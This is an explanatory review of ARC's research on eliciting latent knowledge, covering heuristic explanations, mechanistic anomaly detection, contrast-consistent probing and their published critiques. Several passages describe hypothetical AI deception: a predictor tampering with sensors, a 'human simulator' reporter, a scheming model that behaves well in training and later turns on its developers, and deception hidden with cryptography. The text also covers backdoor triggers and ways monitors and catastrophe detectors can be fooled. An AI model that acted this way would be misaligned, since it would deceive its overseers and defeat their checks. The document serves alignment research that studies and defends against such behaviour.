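For instance, if each of two neurons is active on half of all inputs, a heuristic argument that treats them as independent puts the chance that both are active at 25%. If someone then points out that both neurons copy the same earlier neuron, the estimate rises to 50%. Such a discovery forces a heuristic argument to change, though it would not invalidate a proof. ARC asked whether a general procedure, called a heuristic estimator, could accept all the sensible arguments of this kind and reject spurious ones. It listed properties such a procedure should have, but no existing candidate had them all.

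ARC intends these explanations for an algorithm, not for people, so an explanation could be as large and as incomprehensible as the network it describes. Most interpretability research aims for a partial understanding that humans can follow, whereas ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes the goal as full understanding by an algorithm. ARC therefore gives up the chance that a person might recognize a V-shape neuron at a glance, but its method could still work on a network whose parts people have no words for.

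### Finding a glider without knowing what one is

ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* (December 2022) works through a small example. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps. Scientists who don't know the game's rules watch two sensors, A and B, each of which detects whether one cell is alive. The sensors are 25 cells apart on a diagonal, so a glider takes 100 steps to travel between them.

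Sensors A and B each fire on 0.1% of steps. If they were independent, A would fire and B would follow exactly 100 steps later on 0.1% × 0.1%, or 0.0001%, of steps. The scientists see this pattern 100 times as often, on 0.01% of steps. They guess that something travels from A to B and call it a glider, though they have no idea what it looks like.

They train a model that reproduces the sensor readings. ARC supposes that the model fills a grid at random with 10% of the cells alive, runs the game for 1,000 steps, and prints what the sensors would report. The simplest heuristic argument about this model treats every cell as independent. It puts the share of live cells at 5% after one step, about 0.75% after two, and almost zero soon after. The real share falls much more slowly, because neighboring cells are strongly correlated and some groups of cells become stable. More importantly, this argument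 also treats A and B as independent, so it can't explain the pattern.

A better argument adds a chain of events. The starting grid contains a glider with a probability of about 0.004% per cell. The cells in front of the glider will probably be empty, and if they are, the rules of the game carry it through A and then, 100 steps later, through B. This argument predicts A-B patterns on about 0.004% of steps, which is less than half the true rate but 40 times the rate expected from coincidence.

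The argument now provides a test for each new A-B pattern. A program checks whether the five cells appeared and whether the path was clear. If both are true, the pattern came from a glider. Otherwise, it came from something else. The scientists only have to notice a correlation and find out why the model reproduces it, without describing a glider or labeling an example of one.

### How much of the explanation to trust

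A realistic explanation would contain many mechanisms, some of which might be bad. Even if nobody tampers with a sensor in the training data, the predictor may assign tampering a small probability, so a complete explanation of why the diamond looks safe would include tampering. Nothing in the explanation would label that part as tampering.

ARC's answer is to assume the worst about the rare mechanisms. In its simplest version, *N* separate reasons produce the safe-looking diamond, with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_N$. The developers choose a small number ε that they believe is larger than the share of all the bad reasons together. A set of reasons *S* is "plausibly good" if it accounts for nearly all of the effect in training:

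$$\sum_{k\in S}p_k\;\ge\;(1-\varepsilon)\sum_{k=1}^{N}p_k.$$

For a new input, the algorithm searches for the plausibly good set that explains the diamond's appearance least well, and flags the input if that set leaves the appearance unexplained. When each appearance has a single reason, this amounts to flagging every input whose reason accounted for at most a fraction ε of the training cases.

In the Game of Life, another small pattern, the acorn, might occasionally set off both sensors. Suppose gliders explain 99.99% of the correlation between A and B, acorns explain the other 0.01%, and the scientists set ε at 0.1%. An argument that leaves out acorns still explains enough of the training data, so the algorithm flags any A-B pattern due to an acorn. In its 2021 report, ARC hoped that the simplest good argument would leave out such cases automatically. It later decided that this wouldn't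 always happen.

The rule can also flag harmless cases. If a billion equally common mechanisms keep objects in place, and ε is one in a billion, each is rare enough to leave out. ARC thinks developers could manage this by choosing a smaller ε, or by asking the AI for plans whose reasons are as varied as the normal ones.

If an argument could be divided too freely, the algorithm would flag every new input. Each input has some property that was rare in training, such as a particular combination of live cells, and an argument restricted to inputs without that property would explain almost all of the training data but not the new input. ARC hopes to prevent this by starting from one explanation and allowing only parts of it to be removed. If the property appears nowhere in that explanation, the explanation can't be divided by it.

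### Telling a clever defense from a clever theft

Suppose nobody tries to steal the diamond in any of the training cases. Later a robber arrives, and the vault prevents the theft with an ingenious defense. The diamond is safe for a new reason, so the detector may flag the defense just as it would flag tampering. Similarly, if a machine in the Game of Life produces a stream of gliders, the explanation based on random starting cells doesn't cover them. As ARC puts it, the scientists wanted a detector of gliders, not of anomalies, and an anomaly detector alone would not solve ELK.

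ARC's proposed repair uses two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If the vault defends the diamond, both sensors give normal readings because the diamond is safe. If a robber tampers with both sensors, a safe diamond is not the common cause of their readings. The algorithm should therefore look for the latest common cause of the two readings and ignore whatever led to it.

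To do this, the algorithm again looks for an explanation that covers the training data but fails on the new input. This time the explanation must account for each sensor's reading on the new input, and the only thing it may leave unexplained is why the readings agree. After a successful defense, no such explanation exists, because explaining either reading requires the step from the defense to the safe diamond, and explaining the training data already requires the step from a safe diamond to agreement between the sensors. After tampering, an explanation can include the tampering with the camera and with the plate but leave out the link between them.

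This reasoning leads to a strict standard for what counts as a particular kind of object. ARC's example is a strawberry, which it would identify as the usual cause of a certain shape, color, flavor and so on. A strawberry that a robot picks from a field should count, but an atom-by-atom copy shouldn't, because its properties occur together as a result of a copying machine rather than the usual biology. Christiano at first considered this a flaw but came to think it was right, since an AI that promised to move a person across town shouldn't kill them and build a replica at the destination.

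ARC wasn't sure that the two-sensor method would work. It isn't clear what it means for two sensors to be correlated in a single case. ARC put the idea aside until it had a better account of explanations.

### A test on models with two ways of answering

Christiano encouraged experiments on this problem because existing models already pose difficult cases of anomaly detection, though not of ELK. The clearest case is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. The detector gets clean data and has to recognize inputs that contain the trigger. Christiano also suggested more natural cases, such as a story in which a character answers a question wrongly, either because the model lacks the answer or because it predicts that the character wouldn't know it.

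Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, ran a large test of this kind. They adapted datasets that Belrose and other colleagues had built to study whether probes can recover a model's knowledge. In these datasets, questions with the name Alice are paired with correct answers, and questions with the name Bob are paired with answers from a faulty rule. The researchers fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to answer according to the name. The detector is given only Alice's examples and must then flag when a model is using Bob's rule.

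With two names, a detector could succeed by noticing that a prompt didn't contain "Alice". The researchers therefore used 16 names for each character. They trained the detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names and tested them on hard questions with twelve other names of each type. On almost every task they compared, the extra names made detection harder or no easier.

Most of the detectors look for statistical outliers. A typical one computes the average activation μ on trusted examples and a matrix Σ that records how the activations vary together. It then gives a new activation *h* the score

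$$d(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)},$$

which is large when *h* is far from the average in a direction where trusted activations rarely vary. Other detectors used estimates of how much the answer would change if part of the network were altered.

The researchers measured success by AUROC, the chance that a random Bob example gets a higher anomaly score than a random Alice example. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The table shows the average and best AUROC across detectors for six of the tasks.

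| Task | Mistral: average | Mistral: best | Llama: average | Llama: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

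Detection was often nearly perfect in arithmetic and close to guessing elsewhere, particularly on Llama, the more capable model. No detector was effective across all models and tasks. The best scores also overstate how well the method would work in practice, because a developer facing an unknown anomaly couldn't tell in advance which detector would do best.

Some of Llama's scores were low because it hadn't really learned to answer differently for Bob on a few tasks, including the science questions, so there was little to detect. But it had learned to do so for populations and sentiment, and the detectors still did poorly on those tasks.

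The science questions also show how harmless novelty can interfere with detection. The answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. A detector trained only on the easy questions could therefore rate an honest answer to a hard question as unusual as a dishonest one. Johnston and colleagues did not intend this imbalance, but developers who train a detector on cases people can check may well create a similar one.

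The results are weaker evidence about ARC's plan, because none of these detectors uses an explanation of why the model answers as it does. *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, gives two reasons to expect detectors that use explanations to do better. Simple outlier detection treats every direction in the activations as equally important, although some affect the model's behavior much more than others. It may also miss an anomaly that depends on a combination of activations, such as the product of three of them. ARC would first find the features that explain the model's good performance, then look for outliers only among those.

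One result gives this argument some support. When Mistral judged whether one sentence implied another, a common outlier detection method scored 0.51 on the activations and 0.96 on estimates of how much each part of the network affected the answer. But detectors that used these estimates did slightly worse overall than those that used activations, and simply combining the two didn't help. The estimates sometimes reveal a change that the activations alone don't, but they aren't yet a reliable way to find one.

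### A former insider's objections

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he came to doubt that the plan could work. His posts, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, are the most detailed criticism of the plan, and ARC recommends them to readers who want to understand the objections.

Matolcsi doubts that any boundary will separate tampering from harmless novelty. Suppose the training data contains no nanobots, and a robber sends a swarm of them to seize the diamond. The vault builds its own swarm and shoots them down, and the diamond drops back into place. It's hard to see why a detector should class this as the usual reason and a forged video as an unusual one. Others at ARC agreed that such false alarms would occur but expected them only in outlandish cases, while Matolcsi feared that any new type of drill a robber brought would cause one.

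While Matolcsi was at ARC, its main answer was that tampering is fragile. If the vault carries out only half of a tampering plan, one camera may show a diamond while another shows an empty pedestal, whereas if it carries out only half of an honest plan, the robber may get the diamond but the cameras will still agree with each other. A developer could therefore use the predictor to see what would happen if parts of a plan were missing, and reject any plan that sometimes leads to contradictory pictures.

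Matolcsi liked this idea and supported experiments with it, but saw ways it could fail. An AI could hire people to tamper with the cameras, and they would either do the whole job or not turn up. An honest AI might also appear to have tampered with the cameras. If a robber attacks every camera and the AI defends them all, removing half of the AI's actions leaves half of the cameras showing the robber's forgery. ARC had no solution to the last case. Matolcsi also saw little connection between the idea and heuristic explanations, and thought ARC had added it after noticing that the original plan couldn't handle novelty.

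A different difficulty arises with a scheming model, which behaves well in training because that helps it gain power later, and turns on its developers when that helps more. If the reason is described broadly, as gaining power, it is the same for both actions, so a detector would find nothing unusual about the betrayal. A narrower description would catch the betrayal but bring back the false alarms. ARC's 2022 post assumes that some description in between will avoid both problems, and Matolcsi never understood why one had to exist.

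Matolcsi worries most about whether explanations can be found at all. A language model completes "Barack" with "Obama" because the names appeared together in its training data, and nothing inside the model explains this further. An explanation therefore has to include some facts of this kind without explaining them. ARC calls these facts empirical regularities. But an explanation must account for why the model is helpful whenever people test it, because the model could be doing this to deceive them.

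An explanation that goes too deep also fails. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity explains both. A search that rewarded deeper explanations could end up rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the deception. ARC called the problem of directing the search towards what matters "capacity allocation", and hoped that a well-designed loss would solve it. Matolcsi saw no plan for designing such a loss, and no concrete algorithm for any other part of the method. He put the chance that the full plan would succeed at about zero, while his colleagues usually put it at 10 to 20%.

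### How ARC replied

ARC didn't dispute most of this. One of its researchers replied that false alarms and empirical regularities were among the most serious objections, though Christiano still expected to overcome them. The researcher thought the best reason to do the work was a more modest goal, a formal theory of explanations good enough to apply to neural networks. Such a theory would probably be useful for something, just as a complete human understanding of a network would be. After further discussion, the researcher conceded that no realistic application could avoid empirical regularities, since any model worth worrying about learns from real data.

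A newer copy of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* includes a later reply from ARC's side, which says that the plan became much more concrete over the following year and no longer seems to need capacity allocation. That would remove one of Matolcsi's main reasons for pessimism, but it doesn't explain how a detector should treat the nanobots.

Jacob Hilton, who leads research at ARC, had published an overview that presented heuristic explanations as the foundation for the rest of ARC's work. Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who had spent about three months at ARC on a work trial, thought the research was useful but saw no strong evidence that heuristic explanations should be the foundation. He compared ARC to the physicist Stephen Wolfram, who hopes to derive all of physics from simple grid-based programs like the Game of Life. In both cases, interesting results about the proposed foundation (simple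 programs for Wolfram, independence for ARC) wouldn't show that it is the right basis for understanding physics or networks.

Vaintrob also thought ARC asked for too much generality. Successful theories in physics often rely on properties of real systems that persist under small changes, and physicists found those properties by starting from real examples. ARC's worst-case method discourages relying on such properties because a future network might lack them.

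Hilton called this probably the best critique of the agenda he had read, and accepted part of it. He was comfortable defending the broad claim that explanations of networks should be mathematical instead of stories people tell about their parts. He was less committed to ARC's particular versions of that claim, and thought ARC had spent too much time on the narrowest one. He also thought story-based interpretability had so far done little to beat simple methods on practical tasks. Vaintrob answered that by this standard, Darwin would have deserved no credit until someone used his theory to breed better crops.

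Vaintrob later withdrew one of his criticisms, that ARC was forcing together two unrelated things, logical proof and statistical estimation. In *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, he explains that a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson changed his mind. He had missed the "no-coincidence principle", a name ARC takes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. The principle holds that when a mathematical object has an extremely surprising property, there is a reason for it. *A computational no-coincidence principle* presents ARC's attempt to state this precisely for a restricted class of cases.

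Suppose a program turns 20 input bits into five output bits and never prints 00000. A random function would avoid that output on all 1,048,576 inputs with a probability of about 1 in 10<sup>14,458</sup>, so something about the program must explain it. Perhaps the last output bit depends on only three of the input bits. Three bits have eight possible settings, so the chance that the last bit is 1 for all of them is 1 in 256, a much less surprising coincidence. Some steps in such an explanation are logical and others are statistical, which is why Vaintrob came to accept that one theory might need both.

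He still thinks ARC emphasizes logic too much and experiments too little, and that it lacks results exciting enough to show the approach is productive. He also expects cryptography to limit the approach. A program can have a surprising property for a reason that nobody could discover without a secret key, so it might be impossible to explain the behavior of an AI that hid its deception this way.

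### From anomalies to estimates

In 2025 ARC chose a more concrete goal, which is to estimate how a network behaves at least as well as random sampling does. ARC motivates this with a "catastrophe detector" *C*, which outputs 1 if an AI's action is catastrophic and 0 if not. Developers could then train the AI, *M*, to reduce

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[C(M(x))\big],$$

the probability of catastrophe over some range *D* of situations. The obvious way to estimate this number is to try many situations, but if catastrophes are very rare, developers may never see one.

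Understanding the network's structure could help estimate the probability of very rare catastrophes. Suppose an action is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each has a probability of one in a million, and the network's structure shows that they are independent. Catastrophe then has a probability of 10<sup>−18</sup>. Estimating that probability directly would take about 10<sup>18</sup> samples, while estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about three million in total.

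ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network has a reasonably short explanation that an algorithm can use to estimate the network's average output about as accurately as sampling does. Averaging *n* random samples gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of the network's output divided by *n*, and the algorithm's error must be no larger when it uses the same amount of computation. The algorithm must meet this standard for typical questions about the network, not just one, because otherwise the explanation could just contain the answer.

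The algorithm must also be mechanistic, meaning that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure. Suppose a crude estimate from the weights is that a network's average output is 0, but the first 100 inputs tested all give 1. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. If there are 2<sup>20</sup> possible inputs, a mechanistic algorithm would estimate about 0.0001, because it has found no reason to expect the untested inputs to give 1 as well. This matters for safety because a model's good behavior in a thousand tests is weak evidence that it will keep behaving well if nobody knows why it did so in the tests.

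ARC has made progress on small cases. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) presents an algorithm that outperforms sampling on simple networks with wide layers and random weights. The algorithm, a version of a method ARC first described in 2022, passes an approximate probability distribution through the layers instead of running the network on particular inputs. ARC has also started a public contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, to improve its algorithms for such networks. Networks with random weights contain none of the knowledge that ELK aims to elicit, so the harder test will be to extend these results to large trained models.

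Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. His *Returning to ARC* (2026) describes a plan to explain why a model does well in training, use the explanation to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and build a better loss from those predictions. The plan assumes that everything a network does has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network was, to which he gives less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. If the approach fails, he sees a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

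The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now describes its research as producing formal mechanistic explanations of how neural networks behave, and ELK is no longer the organizing goal. Hilton's earlier overview named ELK as one of ARC's two central problems, but ARC now considers that overview out of date in many respects. Christiano's announcement mentions the original idea only in a footnote. He still believes explanations will help developers define losses in terms of what causes an observation, as the 2022 plan intended, but ARC has spent little time on this recently because finding any explanation seems to be the main obstacle.

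A catastrophe detector that is less capable than the AI it watches can still be fooled, just as a camera can, even if we can estimate precisely how often it will raise an alarm. *Competing with sampling* acknowledges this difficulty but largely leaves it for later.

The new program still combines reading a model with training it. Christiano hopes that gradient descent can find the explanations and that developers can then train against them. He considers the most ambitious interpretability work, which aims for an understanding strong enough to use in training, quite similar to ARC's approach but less likely to succeed.

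## Searching activations for answers that are consistent

ARC wanted to train a reporter with consistency checks as well as human labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used no labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), trains a probe on a language model's activations using little more than the rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true. CCS belongs to both of ARC's routes because it reads the model's internals with a probe trained by gradient descent. Burns and colleagues also treated ELK as an experimental problem about existing models rather than a search for a method that works in the worst case.

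### How the search works

The method starts with a set of yes-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and needs no answers to them.

1. For each question, write a contrast pair: the question followed by "Yes" ($x^+$), and the question followed by "No" ($x^-$). One of the two is true.
2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations, $\phi(x^+)$ and $\phi(x^-)$.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and the average of all the "No" texts from each "No" text. Otherwise the easiest difference to find would be which word came last.
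4. Train a probe that turns each normalized activation $\tilde\phi(x)$ into a probability that the text is true, $p(x)=\sigma(\theta\cdot\tilde\phi(x)+b)$. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

Training chooses θ and *b* to minimize the average, over all *n* pairs, of two terms:

$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\underbrace{\big[p(x_i^+)-(1-p(x_i^-))\big]^2}_{\text{consistency}}+\underbrace{\min\{p(x_i^+),\,p(x_i^-)\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}\Big).$$

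The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could meet that condition by outputting 0.5 for every input, so the confidence term penalizes the probe unless one of the two probabilities is low. After training, the probe's probability of "yes" is the average of $p(x^+)$ and $1-p(x^-)$.

Suppose each activation is a single number. The activations average 5 for the "Yes" texts and −5 for the "No" texts. For the question about cats, the model's activations are 6 and −6, so the normalized activations are 1 and −1. The table gives the loss on this pair for five possible probes.

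| θ | *b* | $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency | Confidence | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Yes |
| −2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | No |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Undecided |
| 0 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.59 | Undecided |
| 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 1.36 | Undecided |

The loss rules out the last three probes but doesn't distinguish between the first two, which give opposite answers. Another method is needed to determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues outline a way to do this without labels, but in their evaluation they scored both possibilities on the test set and kept the better one, so no probe could score below 50%.

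### What it achieved in 2022

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets, which included film reviews, news topics, story endings and common-sense questions, with about nine differently worded prompts for each dataset. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across the five models that had not already trained on most of the datasets. Asking the models directly, and correcting for any general preference for one answer, gave 67.2%. A probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between asking directly and supervised probing.

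The four-point gain is small, and it came from 2022 models on questions that people can also answer. But many readers were surprised that a probe trained without labels for what was true could compete with the model's own answers.

In one experiment that came closer to ELK, the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, hoping that the models would continue the pattern. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS on the same model stayed accurate, at 83.8%. The model seems to give wrong answers while its activations still carry the right ones. However, a prefix of correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so the unfamiliar format may have confused UnifiedQA more than the false content did.

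Burns and colleagues also compared CCS with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which data varies most. Applied to the differences between the two activations in each pair, PCA reached 70.1%, even though it uses no rule about truth. Most of the success therefore seems to come from the contrast pairs, whose two statements are nearly identical except that one is true and the other false.

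### Why truth might stand out

Burns argued more broadly that such a method should work even on models that know more than people, because most features of a text don't satisfy the two terms of the loss. For instance, a detector of formal language is inconsistent because it gives a question nearly the same score whether "Yes" or "No" follows it.

Burns acknowledged an important exception, a feature that represents what a human would say is true. But he expected a model to represent only a few such truth-like features consistently. Researchers could list them by repeating the search and requiring each new direction to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Picking the right one from eight candidates takes only three bits, and picking it from 1,024 takes ten. Burns hoped to make this choice without labels too. On a question that only a superhuman model can answer, the "human" feature should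 give a probability near 50%, while the feature for the model's own view should give one near 0% or 100%.

That last test would work for questions that leave people undecided. In the SmartVault, though, a person who sees flawless footage of a diamond is wrongly sure that the diamond is there. The human feature would therefore be as confident as the other one in the case that ARC worries about.

Christiano thought the main uncertainty was how simply a model represents truth. If a weighted sum of activations can read it off, then reporting the truth is much simpler than any of the human simulator's strategies, and a supervised probe with a complexity penalty should find it too. He thought it more likely than not that this would hold for some time after models pass human ability. On this view, doing without labels matters less than it seems, because supervised and unsupervised probes depend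 on nearly the same assumption.

### What else satisfies the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, disputed the idea that the loss singles out knowledge. The researchers, all but one of them at Google DeepMind, began with a short proof. Take any way of sorting questions into two groups, and let *h*(*q*) be 1 for one group and 0 for the other. Now define a probe by

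$$p(x^+)=h(q),\qquad p(x^-)=1-h(q).$$

The consistency term is $[h-(1-(1-h))]^2=0$. The confidence term is also zero, because either *h* or 1 − *h* is zero. The probe therefore has zero loss, and its answers are just *h*. The grouping could just as well be "questions with an even number of letters" as "questions whose correct answer is yes". With 20 questions there are 1,048,576 possible groupings, and all of them give zero loss.

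A second proof covers probes whose outputs aren't exactly 0 or 1. For any chosen question, replacing both probabilities with one minus their value flips the answer. The loss stays the same once a slight bias in its original formula is corrected.

The proofs show that these probes exist, but not that training will find them. A linear probe can't express most groupings, and Farquhar and colleagues say that the outcome depends on what the probe, the prompt and the training algorithm favor. ARC likewise expected that a preference for simple rules would remove absurd reporters but not the human simulator. So the probes that the search finds in practice are better evidence than the proofs.

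#### Bananas, sheds and Alice

In the first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the other half. CCS and PCA did well without these words, but with them, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. PCA had learned to separate the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts, and so had many of the CCS probes, some of them perfectly. The CCS probes that did this differed from those that didn't only in their random starting point.

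The model still represented whether the review was positive, since a probe trained with labels could recover it, but this information was less prominent than the added word.

Nobody would expect real data to contain such words, so the next experiment added an opinion. Each prompt described a reviewer called Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and gave her opinion of the review, chosen at random to be positive or negative. The unsupervised probes learned to predict Alice's opinion rather than whether the review itself was positive. With a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the researchers had to repeat the opinion several times to get an equally clear result.

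A third experiment left the opinion unstated. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and the prompt's examples showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, though they were accurate on other topics. PCA mostly gave the right answers on the company texts.

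#### The human simulator in a real model

These experiments reproduce ARC's problem in a small form. ARC's human simulator answers a question with $S(q)$, the probability that a person would give after seeing the predicted footage. A person who thinks there is a 90% chance that the diamond is safe will think there is a 10% chance that it isn't, so

$$S(q)+S(\text{not }q)=\sum_w P_{AI}(w)\,\big[P_H(q\mid o(w))+P_H(\text{not }q\mid o(w))\big]=1.$$

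The direct translator's answers add up to 1 for the same reason. Both reporters have a consistency loss of zero, and if the person is confident, both have a low confidence loss. Adding more rules of logic wouldn't distinguish them, as long as the person whose beliefs the model represents also follows those rules. Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to affect future methods too, because powerful models will be able to simulate what other people believe.

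They also doubt that there are only a few rivals. Representing what is true according to different political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet, and each of these representations could pass the test.

The experiments don't prove that the probes found Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out a simpler explanation for the second experiment. The prompt says that Alice thinks the review is "positive" and ends with "I think it is positive", so the probe may only have detected whether the two words match. The probe would still have failed to report on the review, but it would be less like ARC's human simulator. The third experiment is better evidence because its prompt never states Alice's answer.

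### Models trained to give wrong answers

If prominence decides what an unsupervised probe finds, a few labels might help point it at the truth. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 datasets. The 96 "quirky" models answer correctly for Alice and by a faulty rule for Bob. For example, when checking addition for Bob, they accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high. Johnston and colleagues later adapted this setup for anomaly detection.

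The researchers trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. This imitates ARC's baseline strategy, in which people label only the questions whose answers they can be sure of, and it leaves the same ambiguity. "What is true" and "what the model is about to say" differ on Bob's questions but are always the same on Alice's, so the training data can't determine which of the two a probe will learn.

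Mallen and colleagues scored a probe by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

$$\text{share}=\frac{A_{\text{probe}}-A_{\text{Bob}}}{A_{\text{Alice}}-A_{\text{Bob}}}.$$

Here *A* is the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. The upper limit, 0.87, came from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts, and the lower limit, 0.53, came from one trained on Bob's answers in his contexts. The best probe scored 0.79, about three quarters of the way from the lower limit to the upper.

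| Probe | Labels used in training | Share of gap recovered on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions | 75% |
| Logistic regression on single prompts | Alice's easy questions | 68% |
| CCS, trained on Alice's easy questions | Only to decide which end means "true" | 54% |
| CCS, trained on all questions | Only to decide which end means "true" | 15% |

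When the test wasn't restricted to harder questions, the best method recovered 89% of the gap. A probe trained on Bob's hard questions with the correct answers recovered 98%, so most of what the other probes missed was in the activations.

Adding hard questions that nobody can label cut CCS's score from 54% to 15%, which weakens the main argument for CCS, that an unsupervised method should benefit from such questions. CCS was also sensitive to wording. When the researchers varied the style of the prompts for Mistral 7B, the CCS score fell from 67% to about zero, while the best supervised probe only fell from 87% to 83%. One advantage of CCS was that it rarely learned to predict what the model would say.

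Supervised probes avoided that mistake only if the researchers chose the right layer. Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well on the easy questions as it did at its best layer. A developer can apply this rule without knowing the answers to the hard questions.

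This is encouraging for ELK in models like these, but several things make the test easier than ARC's hard case. The researchers knew every answer, and the models had learned about sums and cities in human terms. Fine-tuning also rewarded the models for answering correctly in half of the contexts, which kept the knowledge easy to extract. Bob's mistakes follow simple rules that a model can apply without working out what a person watching a camera would believe. Training also didn't reward the models for hiding their knowledge from a probe.

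### A higher figure that starts from the answer

*MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports better results than any of these on quirky models and two other benchmarks. According to the abstract, the method identifies latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's answer is wrong or evasive. It looks for features that are more active when the correct answer follows the question, keeps those that raise the probability of the correct answer when amplified, and then amplifies them to see what the model says.

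Each of these steps uses the correct answer, so the method can't be applied to a question that nobody can answer, the only kind it's needed for in ELK. It's also unclear whether a success reveals anything the model knew. Given a wrong answer, the procedure would search for features that make that answer more likely, and amplifying them might make the model give it.

The paper's definition of latent knowledge has a related flaw. A model counts as knowing an answer it doesn't give if some direction in its activations ranks that answer above the alternatives. The direction can differ for every question. With four possible answers and activations of 4,096 numbers, such a direction almost always exists for each answer.

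The 78.3% appears only in the abstract and no experiment in the paper supports it, so it is not usable evidence about how often knowledge can be elicited. The stated average accuracy is 84.7%, but the results in the main table average 83.4%. For CCS, the stated figure is 78.5%, but the figure in the table is 74.0%. The paper also credits CCS to Mallen and colleagues instead of Burns and colleagues.

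### Consistency without a probe

Burns later joined a project that applied the same idea to training instead of activations. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, describes an algorithm that labels a whole set of examples at once, looking for labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can easily predict from one another. Developers then fine-tune the model on these labels. This was competitive with training on human labels for spotting common misconceptions, checking math solutions and judging which replies are helpful. The team also used the algorithm to train a chat assistant from the base model of Claude Haiku 3.5, and the assistant did better than a similar one trained with human supervision.

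A developer can use consistency to read a model or to train it, but either way it finds only concepts that are already prominent in the model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a task that the researchers designed to be impossible. They decided that a poem was better if it mentioned the sun, and used the algorithm to label pairs of poems by quality. It did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun.

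One attempt to repair CCS, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), changes the normalization step. The original step removes only the difference between "Yes" and "No", so the most prominent remaining feature may not be knowledge. Cluster-norm first sorts the contrast pairs into clusters, then normalizes each cluster separately. In the first DeepMind experiment, this could remove the difference between "Banana" and "Shed" before the search begins.

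In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) then tested a wide range of methods on less convenient data, using Llama 3.1 models. The methods included CCS, PCA, several ways of prompting, and probes trained with labels on an easier task. A smaller experiment with the cluster repair didn't change their conclusions.

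Their first test repeats the Alice experiment with math problems. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2, which fits the idea that more prominent distractions do more damage. Distractions can also be present in the data already. When the researchers asked which of a set of political claims were factually correct, almost every method sorted the claims more by political leaning than by accuracy.

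The second test concerned rare failures. Developers looking for malicious code will mostly have examples of harmless code. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, only one method ranked safe commands above malicious ones more than 75% of the time. It was a probe trained with labels on a different and very simple task, comparing the sizes of numbers. The probe scored 87% on the larger Llama model but only 67% on the smaller one. The imbalance didn't affect it because it never trained on the code.

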